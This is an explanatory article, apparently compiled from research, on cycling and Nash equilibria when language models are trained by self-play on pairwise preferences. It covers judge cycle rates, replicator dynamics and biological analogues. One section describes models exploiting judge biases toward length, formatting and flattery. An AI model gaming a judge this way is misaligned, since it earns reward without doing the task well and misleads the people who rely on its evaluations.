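# Cycling and Nash averaging when language models are trained by self-play on preferences

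## What is a preference game between language models?

A preference game is a two-player game in which each player is a language model. Both models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and each model's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a function fitted to earlier human choices. Such comparisons are a standard part of training a raw text predictor to be a usable assistant, and developers often repeat them over many rounds, using the model's latest answers each time. But a judge's preferences can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a model can beat its predecessor in every round without being any better than the original.

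### Training on comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and generates one by sampling from that distribution. Viewed this way, the model is called a policy.

A round of preference training begins with a prompt and two answers to it, usually both sampled from the model being trained. The judge chooses one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is normally the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference policy would seldom give.

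Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 as a way to teach behaviour without writing down a numerical reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The method is useful because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also reports that practitioners try to collect comparisons on answers from the current model or its close relatives (on-policy sampling), and that the balance between human and AI verdicts in the newest models is unknown. He points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one it was compared with. Both answers can therefore be wrong, and the data contain no absolute measure of quality.

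Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a version of this training that is simple enough to solve exactly. Take one prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the rival answers, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

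$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_i\,\mu_j\,P_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the policy's win rate against the rivals, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The solution is

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\; e^{\beta w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j .$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with $w_i$, the answer's win rate. With $\beta = 2$, the ratio of the probability of an answer that wins 70 percent of its comparisons to that of one that wins 30 percent grows by a factor of about 2.2. But an answer's win rate depends on $\mu$, and so on which rival answers it was compared with.

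### Scores, ratings and the cycle they cannot hold

Much preference training takes a detour through scores. Engineers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, and then train the policy to earn high numbers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that the judge prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

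$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88.

Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with 10 in place of $e$ and the rating difference divided by 400. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI models by matches between the artifacts they build, gives the conversion as $R = 1000 + (400/\ln 10)\,r$, so one Bradley-Terry point equals about 174 Elo points. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The 1000 is a convention, since only rating differences affect the predictions.

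Neither scale can represent a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each more than half the time. The scores would have to satisfy $r_B > r_A$, $r_C > r_B$ and $r_A > r_C$, which is impossible. Bradley-Terry also requires the odds to multiply along a chain, as *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) shows. If B beats A at two to one and C beats B at two to one, then C must beat A at four to one. More data cannot help, because the limit comes from describing each player's strength with one number. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives the same reason for Elo's failure on rock-paper-scissors.

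### A judge who goes round in a circle

A small example from Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, will serve throughout. Three answers have scores on three criteria, which one might think of as accuracy, clarity and brevity:

- A scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3)
- B scores (0.3, 0.9, 0.6)
- C scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.9)

The judge prefers whichever answer scores higher on most criteria. That means the judge prefers B to A because B scores higher on the second and third, C to B because C scores higher on the first and third, and A to C because A scores higher on the first and second. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three answers average 0.6. In each comparison, the winner is ahead by 0.3 on two criteria and behind by 0.6 on the third, but the judge only counts criteria and ignores the size of the differences.

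Hamm and Zhang apply the example to a system that rewrites its own text and keeps a rewrite whenever the majority of criteria favours it. If the rewrites keep arriving in the order B, C, A, the system accepts every one. This is Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785, with criteria in place of voters. It can occur even when the judge scores every criterion correctly and without noise. The text can even get worse, because if A came back after a full cycle scoring 0.05 lower on every criterion, it would still beat C.

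A reward model represents such a judge poorly. Each of the three answers beats one of the others and loses to the other, so if the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. The fitted model then predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, although the judge always picks the same one. How often real judges have cyclic preferences is an empirical question, but asking for comparisons does not rule them out.

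### The game and its equilibrium

Another approach uses the comparisons directly instead of scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference for policy $\pi$ over policy $\pi'$, written $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, as the probability that the judge prefers an answer from $\pi$ to an answer from $\pi'$ on the same prompt, averaged over prompts and answers. The player who chooses $\pi$ receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the player who chooses $\pi'$ receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

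A game with one prompt and three possible answers can be written as a table. Each entry is the payoff to the player who gives the answer on the left when the opponent gives the answer at the top.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | ½ |

If a player always gives the same answer, an opponent can win every time by giving some other answer. The player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among the answers at random with fixed probabilities. A language model already plays a mixed strategy when it samples an answer, because its policy is a distribution over answers.

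A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a preference game, the two players have the same options and the same judge, so the equilibrium payoff is one half. An equilibrium strategy is therefore one that no opponent beats more than half the time.

For the three answers, finding it takes a few lines. Let a mixed strategy give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, which add up to 1. It must earn at least one half against each single answer:

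- against A: $\tfrac{a}{2} + b \ge \tfrac12$
- against B: $\tfrac{b}{2} + c \ge \tfrac12$
- against C: $\tfrac{c}{2} + a \ge \tfrac12$

Since $a+b+c=1$, the ½ on the right equals $(a+b+c)/2$, and the conditions simplify to $b \ge c$, $c \ge a$ and $a \ge b$. Only equal numbers satisfy all of these, so the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

The equal mix is unbeaten, but it averages only 0.6 on the criteria, the same as A, B or C alone, and A alone ties with it. But if we add a fourth answer that scores 0.7 on every criterion, it beats A, B and C on two criteria each, and the equilibrium becomes that answer alone.

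The equilibrium also changes only slightly when the judge changes slightly, which may not be true of a policy built on scores. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of people, each indifferent between every pair of answers except one, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. When one group is slightly smaller than the others, the fitted reward of one answer is slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time. If the group sizes shift slightly the other way, the policy switches entirely to a different answer. The equilibrium barely moves. With groups of 31.3, 34.3 and 34.3 percent, it gives the three answers with probabilities of 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 percent. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy would make the switch less abrupt, so the contrast is greatest when that penalty is weak. Users may not want an even mix, though. Munos and colleagues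 think it reflects a divided population better than a single winner does, which seems right for matters of taste but is less convincing where one of the answers is true.

### Where the idea came from

Training towards this equilibrium grew out of work on search engines. Yue and colleagues formalised the dueling bandit problem in 2009. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of web pages, and observes only which one wins. Most early methods assumed that some single option beats all the others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped that assumption and looked for a "von Neumann winner", a randomised choice that beats or ties every option. This is the equilibrium strategy described above, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If a single option does beat all the others, the von Neumann winner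 always chooses it.

Munos and colleagues applied this target to language models and tested it on text summarisation. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one model can play both sides in the search, because two identical copies in a symmetric game receive identical updates and so stay identical. Training a model on comparisons between its own answers, or between its answers and those of earlier versions, is called self-play. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, an answer's reward is the share of the model's other recent answers that it beats. On cyclic preferences over three options, their method came very close to the equilibrium mix, while training through a reward model always ended up at a single option. They experimented on small problems of this kind and on simulated robots, not on language models.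 Their general guarantee applies to the average of all versions in a run, which may not resemble the last version.

### Settling, circling and learning the judge's mistakes

Self-play can settle, meaning that the policy stops changing from round to round, either at a mix of answers or with nearly all its probability on one. Chen and colleagues prove that some training settings guarantee convergence. They also prove that when the judge's preferences follow a strong, consistent ranking, aggressive updates on the model's own answers can drive the policy to extremes, where it also settles but gives less varied answers.

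It can also cycle. For example, with the same three answers, we can start with a model that gives A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. We apply the update rule above with $\beta = 2$, using the current model in each round as both the source of rivals and the reference policy. At first, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons because most of its rivals are A, and after three rounds B makes up 60 percent of the answers. By then, C wins most often. After seven rounds, C makes up 51 percent of the answers, which in turn favours A. Each shift correctly follows the judge's preferences, but the model makes no overall progress.

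The model can also learn what the judge wrongly rewards, even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle. Lambert lists known biases in preference data toward long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and good openings. A judge who always prefers the longer of two answers has perfectly consistent preferences, so a single score describes them and training can settle on answers that are far too long. *RSPO* (2025), a paper on self-play with added penalties, points out that a learned judge may be accurate only on answers like those of the reference policy, so the risk grows as the model moves away from that policy. Its example is PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. After several rounds of self-play, the model's answers may lie well outside the range where such a judge is reliable. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy therefore also serves to keep the model's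 answers within that range.

These outcomes can overlap. A model may cycle among answers that all exploit the same bias in the judge, or settle at an exact equilibrium of a game whose judge has the wrong preferences. In either case, its win rate against the previous version can look very good for many rounds.

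## How often do people and model judges prefer in cycles?

Preference cycles matter for training only if real judges have them. Researchers have found cycles in zero to 23 percent of the cases they checked. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they count cycles, and on a strict count most model judges fall below 5 percent. For comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

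### Two judges on one benchmark

The most detailed measurement comes from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of about 800 instructions on which a judge model normally compares each competitor's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers from 20 models. Because model judges often favour an answer for its place in the prompt (position bias), they showed every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the judge's probabilities.

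They then examined four sets of three models, chosen so that the gaps in ability between neighbours were wide or narrow. In their main count, they treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie, and any three inconsistent verdicts as a violation. Violations included full cycles and cases such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. In an appendix they repeated the count without the tie band, which leaves essentially only the full cycles. The table gives the percentage of instructions with a violation on each count.

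| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, full cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, full cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide, wide | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| wide, narrow | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| narrow, wide | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| narrow, narrow | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The headline rates of 4 to 8.5 percent and 21 to 23 percent therefore mostly reflect ties. A judge with a consistent ranking can fail the test because of ties. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, each 52 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that it will prefer A to C 54 percent of the time. The test can record this as two ties and a win, which counts as a violation even though a single ranking explains all three numbers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on the consistency of model judges, cites a finding by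 Wang and colleagues that ties cause 85 to 90 percent of violations.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate drops so steeply because of its position bias. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first, averaging its results over both orders gives about 50 percent, which is a tie.

For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were most common by both measures when all three models were closely matched, and the same pattern held across every triple of the 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Position bias also contributed to GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. In the most closely matched set, 23 instructions produced a full cycle, and on 22 of them, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one verdict. Of the 217 instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, one produced a cycle.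 Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of full cycles from 23 to 47.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. Cycles on single instructions were rare enough that the consistent majority outweighed them. Averaging over the order of the two responses also helped. When each comparison used a single call with the order chosen at random, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

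Even without cycles, the win rates did not fit on one scale. GPT-4-Turbo, as a competitor, tied with GPT-4o at 50 percent, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. On one scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent. Small mismatches like this can change the order of a leaderboard. The team ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20 percent of the models held the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61 percent of positions on average.

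Their remedy was a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results. They compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With an adjustment for answer length, the tournament raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 percent and the Kendall correlation from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. By the Kendall figures, 13 of the 190 pairs of models were ordered differently from the human ranking, down from 17. Without the adjustment, the tournament reduced the number from 35 to 30, so correcting for length mattered more than switching to a tournament.

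The improvement is modest. The tournament stops one arbitrary opponent from deciding the ranking, but it still gives each model a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Adding a model to a list of 20 also takes 20 matches, whereas a fixed baseline needs one. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same agreement from a version that places a new model with about five matches, mostly against opponents of similar strength.

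### Why other measurements differ

Later studies, which used newer judges and different material, found cycle rates of zero to 15 percent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles at a fixed length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after them. A triple counted only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. No combination of judge and layout had more than 1.7 percent cyclic triples, and four of the eight combinations had none. Overall, 13 of 2,032 triples were cyclic.

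But only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples in each combination passed the filter, because swapping the order flipped the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and layout. Zarei and colleagues point out that finding no cycles in 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 percent. The filter also removes the comparisons the judge is least sure about, where cycles are most likely. Still, the result agrees with that of Xu's team, who found one cycle among 217 instructions for which order did not change the verdicts.

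*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports much higher rates for long answers to open-ended questions: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These rates are higher partly because they exclude triples that could not reveal a cycle. For example, if the judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A and C can create a cycle. If the count keeps only triples whose first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, it includes every cyclic triple but only about a third of the consistent ones. In that case, 15.3 percent would correspond to about 6 percent of all triples, and 4.7 percent to less than 2 percent.

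The cycle rate depends just as much on whether one counts prompts or triples of answers. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave judges four answers to each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one cycle. They found cycles on 5.0 percent of prompts with GPT-5.2 and 8.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Four answers make four triples, and if there are no ties, a set with any cycle has one or two cyclic triples, so these rates correspond to roughly 1 to 4 percent of triples. They dropped ties instead of counting them as possible violations, so a judge can have a low cycle rate simply because it often declines to choose. When one judge was given instructions that produced more ties, the share of prompts with cycles fell from 6.7 to 2.3 percent, while accuracy fell from 85.7 to 76.8 percent.

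Even when few triples are cyclic, many documents can have at least one cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, asking about each pair three times. For coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples were cyclic, yet across the four qualities tested, 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a rate of 1 percent gives about one cycle for every two documents.

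The cycles were also unevenly spread across documents. For every judge, the typical document had at most one cyclic triple, but the worst document for Mistral Small had 17 out of 56, close to the maximum of 20 possible with eight summaries. Some clustering is inevitable, because a single verdict that contradicts an otherwise consistent ranking can create several cyclic triples.

### Cycles that come from chance

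A judge with one consistent ranking will still produce cycles if its verdicts are noisy. Suppose the judge's ranking is A, B, C, and let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that it picks A over B on a given occasion. If the verdicts are independent, a cycle can arise in two ways:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,(1-p_{AC}) + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})\,p_{AC}.$$

Suppose answers A, B and C are ranked from best to worst. If a judge picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, then under the Bradley-Terry model it picks A over C about 99 percent of the time, and 2 percent of triples are cyclic. If the judge picks the better neighbour only 60 percent of the time, it picks A over C 69 percent of the time, and 22 percent of triples are cyclic. Noise alone therefore concentrates cycles among near-equal answers, as Xu's team observed. All three answers must be close, because one that is clearly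 better or worse than the other two will almost never be part of a cycle.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles mainly as noise of this kind. They look for an overall ordering that agrees with most of the judge's verdicts, discard the verdicts that contradict it, and reward each answer by its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9 percent on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 51.6 percent for a model trained on raw win rates. Removing conflicting verdicts at random also gave 51.6 percent. Each figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the gain is small. The result is consistent with many cycles being mistakes, but it does not rule out real ones. The team acknowledges that answers may excel in different ways, in which case the method would delete valid preferences.

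Gupta and Kumar also tried removing cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings. They call the violations "sparse noise" in one place and elsewhere say the violations are not random noise, because a few documents account for most of them. However, random noise would also concentrate violations in documents whose summaries are close in quality. A better test is to repeat each comparison many times and take the majority verdict. With enough repetitions, cycles caused by Bradley-Terry noise disappear, while systematic cycles remain.

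### Cycles that remain after averaging

Some cycles arise without any noise. The three answers scored on accuracy, clarity and brevity formed a cycle because the judge preferred whichever answer won on more criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same structure in published benchmark results. It compares models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity, and a model wins if it does better on at least two of the three. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The scores are fixed, so repeating the comparison gives the same cycle.

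They searched for such cycles among 23 models and found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. Each subject has 1,771 possible triples of models, so finding at least one cycle does not mean that cycles are common within a subject. They also identified conditions that rule cycles out. One is that the models can be ordered so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria.

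Model judges also have inconsistencies that persist under repeated questioning. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four domains: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. They asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. If a judge has a single ranking with independent noise around it, and prefers A to B and B to C, then it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C. In nearly every case, the models violated this rule more than any single noisy ranking could explain, and they still did when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A judge can violate the rule without preferring in a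 cycle, but some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several coherent rankings and uses different ones at different times. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the remaining third. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time, and repeating the comparisons would not remove the cycle. On comparisons not used for fitting, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the models' choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemma.

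Mixtures of rankings do not explain all of the results. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fit settled on essentially one ranking, even though a single ranking with independent noise had failed the earlier test in almost every combination. Errors correlated across items could account for some of the remainder, but the researchers say their model cannot distinguish these from multiple rankings. A second ranking also does not always reflect a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

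### Cycles in people

Psychologists have looked for cycles in human choice since the 1950s. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner came first on one quality, second on another and last on the third, as in the example of A, B and C. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in the same direction, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

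In 1969 Amos Tversky tested people on a series of gambles in which each slightly smaller prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the safer gamble when comparing opposite ends of the series, where the difference in odds was too large to ignore. Together these choices form a cycle. Tversky had selected his eight participants because they had already shown signs of this pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common it is. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found a clear violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that most evidence of this kind is consistent with people having a ranking that is coherent at any moment but varies over time. Chawla's team proposes something similar for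 language models.

The human judge in preference training is usually a group, and a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's do. Chawla and colleagues applied their method to human answers to the car dilemma. The largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favored saving doctors and executives over them, and a third had the remaining 15 percent.

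Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume the Luce model, in which each answer has a fixed weight and each person builds a ranking from the top, picking the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. With $n$ answers and at least three people, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - e^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$, where $\mathrm{poly}(n)$ is a polynomial that grows with $n$. A reward model cannot represent a cycle, so when there are many answers it is almost certain to get some of the majority's preferences wrong.

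The theorem concerns whether any cycle exists, not how often cycles occur. In the simplest case, where three people rank the answers at random, a given triple of answers is cyclic with probability 1/18, or 5.6 percent. With 100 answers, about 9,000 of the 161,700 triples would be cyclic, but 94 percent would be consistent. When the weights differ clearly, a larger panel makes a cycle in a given triple less likely, because the majority increasingly follows the weights.

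Liu, Long and colleagues also show that the chance of one answer beating every other by majority shrinks towards zero as the number of answers $n$ grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three people and faster for larger panels. This may matter more for training than their first result, because without such an answer the equilibrium of the preference game must be a mixture of answers.

### Which comparisons does training use?

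The measured rates are averages over answers from different models or different people. In on-policy training, the judge compares several answers from one model, which are likely to be closer in quality. As the model becomes more reliable, it also gives fewer clearly bad answers that would make the comparisons easy. The set of competitors closest in quality in Xu's experiment is therefore a better guide to training than the average over all competitors. Even on that set, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a full cycle on only 2.9 percent of instructions.

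Chance cycles among near-equal answers do limited damage. They add noise to the training signal, but their errors point in different directions and tend to cancel over many comparisons. A systematic cycle pushes the model the same way each time the same mix of answers comes up. Each push is weak if the judge's preferences are close to 50 percent, but it can be strong if the judge counts criteria, as in the example with A, B and C, even though the answers are equally good overall. None of these experiments followed a single model's answers through training, so they do not show how much of the cycling in a training run is systematic.

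## What happens in populations that play rock-paper-scissors?

When three types of animal beat one another in a circle, the type that beats the most common one spreads, so the population keeps shifting from one type to the next. In the simplest model, the shifting never ends, but the types' shares average out over time to exactly the Nash equilibrium. Nearly the same equations describe a language model trained on its own answers by a judge whose preferences systematically form a cycle, with the probabilities of answers in place of the shares of animals. Small changes to the population model can make the cycle widen or die out, and lizards, bacteria and people show several of these outcomes.

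### A population that circles the equilibrium

The standard model, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey along with many variants, is the replicator equation. Each type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(w_i - \bar{w}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, the dot means rate of change, $w_i$ is the type's win rate against randomly chosen members of the population, and $\bar{w}$ is the average win rate. In a preference game, which is zero-sum, $\bar{w}$ is always one half because each win for one side is a loss for the other.

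Take the earlier cycle, in which B always beats A, C always beats B, and A always beats C, and call the shares $a$, $b$ and $c$. The equation becomes

$$\dot{a} = \tfrac{1}{2}a(c-b), \qquad \dot{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}b(a-c), \qquad \dot{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}c(b-a).$$

A grows when C, which it beats, is more common than B, which beats it, and the same rule holds for B and C. Dividing each equation by its share gives the growth rates of A, B and C as $(c-b)/2$, $(a-c)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which add up to zero. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the product $abc$ stays constant.

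Because the product of the three shares stays constant, the population never settles. If A starts at 60 percent and B and C at 20 percent each, the product is 0.024. The population cannot reach the equilibrium, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037, and it cannot lose a type, because the product would then be zero. It follows a closed loop in which B rises to 60 percent, then C, then A again, and no share drops below about 13 percent. If the judge preferred each winner only 55 percent of the time, the loop would be the same but would take ten times as long to complete.

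The same growth rates determine each type's average share over a lap. B's share ends the lap where it started, so its growth rate, $(a-c)/2$, must average zero. A and C therefore have the same average share. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each type averages one third. The population never reaches this equal mix during the lap, just as the tip of a clock hand never passes through the centre of the dial, which is its average position.

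For larger games, the replicator equation gives a bound on how good the average is. Over a time $T$, the logarithm of a type's share grows by $T$ times the amount by which its average win rate exceeds one half. A share cannot exceed 1, so

$$\text{average win rate of } i \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{1}{x_i(0)}.$$

A type's average win rate over the run equals its win rate against the average population. So if every type starts with at least 20 percent of the population, then by time 100 no opponent can beat the average population more than 51.6 percent of the time. In game theory terms, the population has low regret, where regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single option that was best in hindsight.

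Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this behaviour is general. They study two players who each choose the mixture of options that maximises their total past payoff minus a penalty, such as one for concentrating on too few options. One penalty gives the replicator equation and others give different learning rules, all with regret that shrinks as $1/T$. In any two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium using every option, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

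When no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses just one option. That would happen in the earlier example if the model could also give the fourth answer, which beats A, B and C.

### Why updating in rounds makes the circle wider

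The replicator equation describes continuous change, but training proceeds in rounds. Each round of the update in the earlier example multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\beta(w_i - 1/2)}$, then divides all the probabilities by their total, $Z$, so they add up to 1. The three exponents sum to zero, so the multiplication leaves $abc$ unchanged, and the division reduces it by a factor of $Z^3$.

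$Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta(w_i - 1/2)}$ over the model's answers, and the average exponent is zero. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the average of the exponentials is greater than $e^0 = 1$ unless all the exponents are equal. When all three answers have nonzero probability, the exponents are equal only at the equilibrium, so everywhere else $Z$ exceeds 1 and the product shrinks in every round.

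In the earlier run with $\beta = 2$, the product falls from 0.024 to 0.008 in seven rounds. A's share falls to 3 percent, below the continuous loop's minimum of 13 percent. When $\beta$ is small, halving it roughly halves the loss per lap, but no fixed $\beta$ eliminates the loss.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights updates move away from an equilibrium that uses every option and towards the edge, where some option has probability zero. Their result also covers players with different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung independently proves the result for constant steps in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. He also shows that if the steps are small enough and the only equilibrium uses every option, at least two probabilities fall almost to zero and recover infinitely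 often.

*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* explains that average play comes as close to the equilibrium as one likes if the steps are small enough, even while actual play spirals outwards.

### Lizards that take turns

The best-known natural example is the side-blotched lizard of California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories, blue males guard smaller ones, and yellow males hold none but sneak into other males' territories to mate with the females there. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) uses as its first example a study by Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively, who followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They tracked between 62 and 127 males a year from 1991 and mapped which females lived on whose territory. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow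 in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

One lap in six years is too little to distinguish a permanent loop from a spiral, and shares can also fluctuate for other reasons. The stronger evidence comes from comparing males with different neighbours, which showed that each colour did well beside the one it was supposed to beat. In 1992, for each orange neighbour, a blue male had sole access to 0.11 fewer females on average, while a yellow male gained 0.23. For each yellow neighbour, a blue male gained shared access to 0.25 females.

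The original model assumed that each colour had its own genetic variant. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two variants, one for orange and one for blue. Yellow males appear to develop from the same genes as blue ones. It is still unclear what decides a male's colour, but Corl suggested to The New York Times (2026) that males might turn blue only if they manage to win some territory. In the team's simulations, this arrangement preserved the mix of colours better than three separate variants did. One likely reason is that yellow males can reappear after a run of bad years as long as the blue variant survives.

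### Uneven cycles and the survival of the weakest

Real contests are rarely symmetric. Let B beat A by a margin $r$, meaning that B's win rate against A is $\tfrac12 + r$. Let C beat B by $s$, and A beat C by $t$. At an equilibrium that uses all three, each option must gain as much from its victim as it loses to its enemy:

$$t\,c = r\,b, \qquad r\,a = s\,c, \qquad s\,b = t\,a.$$

The solution is $a : b : c = s : t : r$, so each option's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two.

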